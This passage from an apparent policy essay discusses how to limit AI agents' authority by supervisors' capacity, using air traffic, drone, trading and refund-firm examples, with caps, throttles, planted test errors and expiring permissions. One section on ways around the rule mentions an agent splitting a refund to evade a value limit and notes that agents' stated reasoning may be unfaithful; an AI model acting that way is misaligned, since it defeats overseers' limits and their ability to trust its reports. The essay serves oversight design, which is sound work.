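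Neglect time can also be a misleading target. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The operator can then supervise more robots, but each does less. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that interaction takes more effort as the team grows, because the operator has more to remember about each robot.

### Limits on drones and driverless cars

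In the US, section 107.35 of the federal aviation rules prohibits anyone from flying or observing more than one small drone at a time without a waiver from the FAA. In the EU, an operator that wants one pilot to fly several drones at once generally needs an individual authorisation based on a risk assessment.

A limit of one drone per pilot is easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to count them. But the limit doesn't change as drones become better at flying themselves. The FAA has proposed rules, called Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes a statement in the proposal that the industry increasingly relies on technology instead of human intervention for safe flight. DroneXL notes that there would be no pilot under these rules, only a supervisor who makes sure the automation is working. According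 to NAAA, a trade association for agricultural aviation, each company would need an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety and a flight coordinator who oversees individual aircraft.

The proposal would limit how many drones a company with a basic permit can fly at once. DRONELIFE gives the limits as 100 for package delivery and 25 for uses such as agriculture and surveying. Companies would need a certificate to fly larger fleets, and the FAA would assess plans to fly multiple drones case by case, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

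A fleet limit restricts how much can go wrong at one company, but it is a poor measure of supervision. A company with 100 drones is within the limit whether each coordinator is responsible for five drones or 50. The FAA could account for this in its case-by-case assessment by asking for evidence of how many drones a coordinator can handle.

Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the rules were still under federal review. A US transport department official had said the final version would closely match what was already public, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*.

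Neither US federal rules nor Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving sets how many driverless cars one person may oversee, so companies largely choose their own ratio. The German law does require a human technical supervisor who can approve a manoeuvre or switch the vehicle off, and the vehicle must be able to bring itself to a safe stop. In November 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise said that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time, and that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The fan-out formula would have allowed 25 to 50 cars per assistant. Cruise apparently left its assistants some slack, but its figures can't show whether it was enough.

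### Limits on automated trading

Trading is too fast for anyone to approve each order, so regulators require firms to put automatic limits on orders and financial exposure. In the United States, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Some brokers had been letting customers trade under the broker's name without checking their orders first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the rule in 2010 to stop this.

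A broker must now have controls that reject an order if it would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance. If a customer with a $10 million limit has already used $9.5 million, for example, the software must block her order for another $1 million before it reaches the market. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or to have a mistaken price or size. The broker must keep the controls under its own direct control, review them at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them annually.

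Since January 2018, RTS 6, the EU's technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, has required limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. While an algorithm is trading, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately. RTS 6 requires firms to have enough skilled staff to manage the systems, but doesn't specify how many algorithms one person may monitor.

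RTS 6 also requires a throttle on repeated trades. After an algorithm has carried out a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Most safeguards need a person to notice a fault and stop the machine, but the throttle works even if nobody notices. Suppose a faulty algorithm places ten €50,000 orders a second. If an alert takes five seconds and a trader needs another minute to stop the algorithm, it will have placed 650 orders worth €32.5 million. A throttle set at 200 would stop it after 20 seconds and €10 million, even if the trader had left her desk.

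### What Knight Capital shows about enforcement

The market access rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital failed. Knight had a limit, but it wasn't connected to any system that could reject orders. The rule left Knight to choose its own limits and judge whether its controls complied, and the regulator found the weakness only after the loss.

A broker has a strong interest in limiting its customers' trading because it may have to cover their losses, but it is a less independent check on its own software. An airline, by comparison, can't decide that a crowded sector has room for one more of its flights. The regulator could have asked Knight to send a harmless test order over the limit and show that the system blocked it, which would have exposed the missing connection.

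Knight's $12 million penalty was less than 3% of its trading loss, so the threat of such a penalty could have added little to its existing reasons to be careful. Knight's failure alone doesn't show that the rule is ineffective, because similar controls may have blocked many faulty orders at other firms, and those cases would rarely become public.

### What AI agents lack

Air traffic flow management works well because activity can be counted, workload is measured, an authority can refuse more activity, and there is a safe state to fall back on. Remote operation and trading meet some of these conditions, while AI agents in offices often meet none.

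| Activity | What supervisors can count | Measured workload | Who can refuse more | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European air traffic | Flights entering a sector | Minutes of controller work per hour | Air traffic flow managers | Waiting on the ground |
| Small US drones | Drones per pilot | None, since the limit is one | The FAA | Landing |
| Automated trading | Orders and money at risk | None required | The trading firm or its broker | No new orders, though existing positions remain |
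| Office AI agents | Often nothing comparable between tasks | Rarely any | Usually the manager who wants the work done | Depends on the task |

The number of AI agents is a poorer guide to supervisors' workload than the number of flights, because one agent might summarise a report while another changes 5,000 customer records, and some agents start others to help them. Counting actions is not much better, because reading a file and deleting it would each count as one. Flights also differ in how much work they cause, so EUROCONTROL simulates the tasks each one creates. A firm could do the same for a repetitive job such as settling refunds, but it would be much harder for a general office assistant, whose next task might be unlike any the firm has measured.

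Measuring the supervisor's workload is probably the easiest condition to meet. A firm can time its reviews and test its reviewers with planted errors. But many offices have no forecast of that workload. An air traffic manager can see tomorrow's flight plans, while someone supervising AI agents in an office may have ten approval requests now and 200 in an hour because a colleague has started a large project.

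The lack of an independent authority is more an organisational problem than a technical one. A refund manager whose bonus depends on fast payments is in a similar position to an airline that sets the capacity of its own airspace sectors. Her firm could give its risk team the power to refuse additional work. This would create an independent authority within the firm, although the risk team would still answer to the same board.

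The safe state varies most. A refund claim can wait overnight with little harm, so the refund firm could hold claims much as air traffic managers hold flights. An agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new database is harder to stop safely, because the company may be unable to use either database. On a telecom network or an electricity grid, AI can stop making changes, but the service has to continue. The operator then needs conventional automation or engineers who can take over at once, and it has to confirm that they are ready before the AI fails.

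## How delegated authority could be tied to supervisory capacity for AI agents

Air traffic managers can refuse a flight because they know roughly how much work it will create for a controller. A firm can similarly limit an AI agent by writing down what it may do, how much of it and for how long, and tightening those terms when its reviewers fall behind. Most designs that organisations and researchers published in 2026 describe in detail what an agent may do, but give less detail on how much of that work a given number of people can supervise.

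### Limits on what an agent may do

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a written record of what one agent may do in one workflow. Its seven sections cover the agent's purpose, working environment, authority, the controls that enforce that authority, required test results, a log of incidents and changes, and sign-offs. The firm using the agent sorts its actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, and names an approver for each action with serious consequences.

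Two requirements make the profile enforceable. First, a technical control must enforce every limit on authority, which Knight Capital's $2 million limit lacked. Second, an agent can't pass on authority it doesn't have. If a refund agent with a $50 limit calls on a payments agent with a $5,000 limit, the payments agent may pay no more than $50 for that request.

To limit approval fatigue, the World Economic Forum's playbook recommends requiring approval only for consequential actions, rotating the approvers and testing them on cases with known answers. But it gives no formula for how many actions a team can supervise, and it treats spending caps mainly as a way to control what the agent costs to run. The playbook is based on workshops and interviews, and it reports no results from firms that have used the profile.

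In *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, Duet, who works at the Forum, supports the profile with the example of a Stockholm café that an AI agent manages as an experiment. The agent ordered large quantities of supplies that didn't match its own menu. Duet blames unclear boundaries and too little oversight. But a list of permitted actions might not have helped, because any café manager has to be able to order supplies. A spending cap or an automatic comparison of orders with the menu would have been more useful.

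Singapore announced its own guidance in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly, and updated it in May. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises firms to block an agent's access to a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it. Users also shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they don't have.

The framework includes a real deployment at Dayos, a software company that replaced its IT helpdesk system with an agent. Dayos first scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step, which made supervisory capacity part of the decision.

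Dayos's agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rate.

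Its first category also looks too broad. Dayos counts password resets and access requests as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, nobody can undo the theft of whatever he reads, and an audit two weeks later would come too late to prevent it.

### Limits on how much it may do

A cap on the value of each payment limits the harm from one mistake, and a cap on payments per minute limits the harm a fault can do before somebody stops it. A daily cap on the number of decisions keeps the work within what reviewers can check, so it is the only one of the three that should depend on how many reviewers the firm has.

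The refund firm needs all of them. If its agent can pay $50 on each of 10,000 claims a day, a fault could cost $500,000, possibly within minutes. If the payment software allows only 14 payments a minute, about twice the average rate, and staff need 90 minutes to notice and stop the fault, the firm loses at most $63,000.

### Authority that has to be renewed

An agent can gain authority without anyone deciding to give it more. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drafts replies to billing questions. While a clerk reviews and sends each reply, the agent only advises. If the firm then lets the agent send replies itself, or makes accepting its drafts the easiest option for a busy clerk, the firm becomes committed to what the agent writes.

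Holmström proposes a "delegation contract", an internal record rather than a legal agreement. It specifies the agent's task, its permissions, the evidence it needs before acting, when it must refer a case to a person, its level of autonomy, and when the firm must reconsider the arrangement. At the lowest level of autonomy, a person takes every action. At the next, the agent acts alone if a case passes set checks, and at the highest, it completes a class of routine cases without prior approval. A senior manager must approve the level.

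Each increase in an agent's authority needs evidence from the same workflow, because success at one task doesn't reliably predict success at another. Holmström cites an experiment in which GPT-4 improved management consultants' speed and quality on some tasks but made their answers to another less accurate. Similarly, a billing agent that explains invoices well may mishandle a customer who can't afford to pay, even though both cases appear on the same screen.

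The firm should review the agent's authority whenever the model or prompt changes, an incident occurs, or the rate at which people overrule the agent shifts without explanation. After each review, the firm renews, narrows or withdraws that authority. The billing workflow is a hypothetical example and has not been tested.

Whether an agent keeps its access after a missed review matters as much as the review date. If access continues until someone withdraws it, a busy manager can postpone the decision indefinitely, but if it expires, she has to act to keep the agent running. IMDA recommends permissions that last only for a set time or session.

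Renewals also use supervisory capacity. A firm with 200 agents that spends half a day per quarter on each agent's renewal needs 400 working days a year, or about two full-time staff. Without that staff time, managers will probably sign renewals without reading them. The firm could reduce the work by renewing low-risk agents once a year.

### Authority that follows the evidence

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting authority continuously with Bayesian statistics, a method of updating beliefs as evidence arrives. The tests concern investment. An AI system reads market data and news, then produces probabilities for the state of the market, a recommendation and a statement of its own confidence. A separately validated process makes a second recommendation, and the organisation acts on a blend of the two:

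action = *α* × AI recommendation + (1 − *α*) × reference recommendation

Here *α* is the AI system's authority. If the AI recommends holding 80% in shares, the reference process recommends 50% and *α* is 0.3, then the organisation holds 59%.

To choose *α*, the organisation first updates its belief about the market. It multiplies the probability it already gave each state by the probability the AI gives, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If it expected a 30% chance of a falling market and the AI says 80%, its new belief is 63%. It then calculates what Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk:

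*H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*

*H* measures how uncertain the belief is, *D* how sharply it has just changed, and *C* the expected loss. The policy looks for the *α* with the best long-run result after subtracting the cost of review and penalties for financial risk, for giving the AI authority when Belief-at-Risk is high, and for departing from the reference recommendation. A cautious organisation can raise the Belief-at-Risk penalty without changing the AI.

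When Dixon varied only the AI's stated confidence, the AI's authority stayed the same. This is sensible, but it gives less protection than it seems to, because the AI also supplies the probabilities. If the AI is wrongly certain of a calm market, the organisation's belief becomes more certain too, which lowers *H* and therefore the measured risk. If the organisation is certain that the market is in its worst state, *H* is zero. Because the three terms are multiplied, Belief-at-Risk is then zero too, however large the expected loss. The model's record of past reliability and its other penalties would have to prevent excessive delegation in these cases.

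Dixon compared the policy with five simpler rules in simulated markets. The policy scored best when the AI was unstable, improving or good, while a rule that switches back quickly to the reference process scored best when the AI was consistently poor. But the score largely measures what the policy is designed to achieve. On investment performance alone, the policy's average rank was no better than that of a rule that relies on the AI above a confidence threshold.

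In simulations where the AI failed, the average worst fall in the portfolio's value was 34.8% when the AI decided alone, 12.5% under the policy, and 11.8% under the reference process alone. Most of the protection therefore came from having a sound alternative to fall back on.

A replay of historical market data gave a more worrying result. As Dixon restored the AI's evidence from a degraded version to the original, the policy raised the AI's authority from 26% to 76%, as intended. However, the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon was testing whether authority responds to evidence, not looking for the best investment strategy, but an organisation would want decisions to improve when it gives the AI more authority. Dixon leaves a trial in live operation to future work.

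The refund firm would have to adapt this policy before using it. It can't blend a refund with a refusal, so *α* would have to become the share of claims that the agent settles alone. The model also penalizes review but doesn't limit its amount, so the policy could require more checks than the reviewers have time to make.

### A rule for the refund firm

Suppose the firm now employs 18 reviewers and plans for each to do 96 checks a day, 80% of what they could manage. Of the 1,728 daily checks, 1,400 go to the suspicious fifth of claims, where reviewers find four times as many errors per check as in a random sample. Another 300 go to a random sample, to measure the agent's raw accuracy. The last 28 are of claims with planted errors, to measure the reviewers' catch rate.

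With *R* targeted checks, catch rate *c*, raw accuracy *a* and target *p*, the coverage formula gives a daily cap of

4*Rc*(1 − *a*) / (*p* − *a*)

At a catch rate of 60%, raw accuracy of 97% and a target of 98%, the cap is 10,080 claims, just enough for the firm's 10,000. The full rule could be:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The agent may refund undelivered goods up to $50, once per order. The payment software rejects anything else. |
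| Daily cap | The risk team recalculates it each morning from the number of reviewers at work. |
| Rate | The payment software allows 14 payments a minute. |
| Reduction | The cap falls by a quarter if any held claim has waited four hours. It also falls if reviewers catch fewer of the week's planted errors. |
| Expansion | The risk team may raise the cap after four weeks of random samples, using the low end of the range for raw accuracy. |
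| Expiry | Authority ends after 90 days unless the risk team renews it. A new model, prompt or tool needs fresh approval. |
| Fallback | Claims over the cap wait, oldest first, while clerks settle what they can by hand. The firm practises this monthly with the agent switched off. |

The risk team controls the cap because the refund manager's bonus depends on fast payments. If three reviewers are ill, the cap falls to about 8,000 that day.

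When held claims build up, a lower cap helps reviewers catch up. At full pace, they clear a backlog of 1,000 claims in 2.3 days under the normal cap and 1.3 days under the reduced one.

A day's 28 planted errors are too few to judge the catch rate, because the result could easily be off by 18 percentage points. Using a week's 196 planted errors reduces this to about seven points. If the catch rate falls to 50%, the cap falls to 8,400. At 40%, the cap falls much further, to 4,200, because checking every suspicious claim would not catch enough errors. Reviewers would also have to search the ordinary claims, where errors are rare.

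Raising the cap needs the most caution because small changes in the accuracy estimate move the cap a lot as the agent approaches its target. Suppose the vendor offers a new version, and the firm runs it for four weeks without letting it pay any claims. After allowing for errors that reviewers miss, the firm estimates from its samples that raw accuracy is 97.8%, with a plausible range from 97.4% to 98.2%. An accuracy of 97.8% would raise the cap to about 37,000 claims, while 97.4% would raise it to about 14,600. The firm should use the lower cap. It also needs the vendor to keep the old version running during the trial.

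### What happens when volume doubles

If the firm started receiving 20,000 claims a day, an agent without a cap would settle all of them and make 600 errors. The reviewers would still catch about 100, so delivered accuracy would fall from 98% to 97.5%. The reviewers would be no busier than before, so the firm might not notice the drop.

Under the rule, the agent stops at 10,080 claims and the other 9,920 go to the fallback. Settling those by hand would take 166 clerks, so most would wait. The cap makes the shortage obvious on the first day, though it doesn't solve it.

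If the increase is permanent, the firm needs 33 reviewers, which is less than double its current 18 because the random sample and the planted errors don't have to grow. It could also keep 18 reviewers if it found an agent with a raw accuracy of about 97.6%.

A temporary increase in claims is harder to handle. If a courier strike doubles claims for three days and nobody settles the excess by hand, 29,760 claims will be waiting when it ends. Because the cap then leaves room for only 80 extra claims a day, the backlog would take more than a year to clear.

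The rule therefore needs an emergency clause. A senior manager outside the refund team could lift the daily cap for up to three days and record the reason, while the limits on value and rate stay in force. The agent would make about 890 errors on the extra claims, costing at most about $45,000, which is probably better than making nearly 30,000 customers wait. If an agent can make large, irreversible transfers, the firm should accept the delay. The firm should also track how often managers use the clause, because using it every month would mean there are too few reviewers.

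### Ways around the rule

Organisations already use several parts of this rule. Air traffic managers base limits on measured workload, trading firms have automatic throttles, and Dayos gives its agent different authority over different requests. The least tested part is tying an AI agent's daily cap to its reviewers' catch rate.

People will have reasons to manipulate the measurements. Reviewers could clear a backlog by approving claims unread, but they would then miss planted errors and the cap would fall anyway. A refund manager who wanted a higher cap could plant obvious errors, so the risk team should choose which errors to plant. The manager could also raise the agent's measured accuracy by sending difficult claims to clerks, which is legitimate as long as the agent's authority then covers only the easier claims.

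An agent that isn't allowed to refund $200 at once might make four refunds of $50 instead. The limit of one refund per order prevents this for a single purchase, but a fraudster can place four orders, so the firm also needs a monthly limit per customer. A manager could try to avoid the cap by dividing the work among several agents. The World Economic Forum treats agents that work together as one system when authorising them, which would prevent this if the agents shared one cap.

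Permitted actions can also do harm in combination. Suppose the agent may change delivery addresses and refund parcels that never arrive. A fraudster could have a parcel sent to a new address, then claim a refund because nothing came to the old one. The firm can require approval for refunds after an address change, but only if it has thought of this combination. Twenty permitted actions make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so nobody will foresee every harmful combination. Limits on total losses cap the damage from those the firm has missed.

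A small shop would struggle to collect enough samples for this rule, and may not need it. With 40 claims a day, it would take seven months to collect the 8,400 samples that the refund firm collects in four weeks, even if it checked every claim. But at three minutes each, one person can read all 40 in two hours, so the simplest rule at that size is to have that person sign off on every decision. A shop with too many claims for this could rely on pooled test results from similar shops, though its own customers and fraudsters may differ.

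### Lessons from administrative law

A risk team can restrain a refund manager, but both answer to a board that profits from the agent. Governments have long supervised people who know more than their supervisors. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on US administrative law, which lets Congress and the courts control expert agencies. The paper is about using AI to help govern AI, and Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, but several of its lessons also apply to a company's agents.

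Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions, and must be explicit when it delegates major questions. Similarly, the refund firm could tell its agent to pay unless there is specific evidence that the parcel arrived, and let only people change the refund policy.

Courts can also review decisions they lack the expertise to make. They ask whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than a justification it invented later. Caputo thinks techniques for examining an AI system's reasoning could eventually provide more assurance than human agencies offer. But IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The firm can test a stated reason. If the agent says it refused a claim because the customer signed for the parcel, a reviewer can remove the signature from a copy of the record and run the claim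 again. If the agent still refuses, the signature probably wasn't decisive.

Agencies must usually let the public comment on proposed rules. A firm that consulted customers might learn that some neighbours sign for everyone's parcels before its agent refused claims over those deliveries. The comparison is weaker for enforcement, because a court can strike down an agency's rule for everyone, while a customer who wins a refund usually changes only her own case. Robodebt lasted for years partly because individual wins had the same limited effect.

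### Outside audits

Governments are beginning to promote outside audits of AI. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's approach includes a registry of auditors. In September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is not legally binding.

An audit of an AI model's developer can't establish whether the refund firm has enough reviewers. The developer is best placed to test the model, disclose its weaknesses, warn customers about updates and keep old versions available. Only the deployer knows which accounts the agent can use, how many claims it settles and who checks them. The EU's AI Act divides duties roughly this way for high-risk systems. Elsewhere, a deployer may have to obtain what it needs by contract. If a vendor won't provide adequate controls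 and logs, IMDA advises firms to restrict the agent's access to sensitive data or choose another product.

Annual audits are also infrequent for systems that can change every month. A deployer could report major changes to its auditor, who would decide whether to review the system again before the next annual audit.

There may not be enough auditors. If 5,000 firms each needed a 20-day audit every year, the work would take 500 full-time auditors. Auditors could save time by testing a firm's controls instead of rereading its decisions. At the refund firm, an auditor could plant 100 errors of her own, attempt a payment over the limit and ask staff to switch off the agent while she watched.
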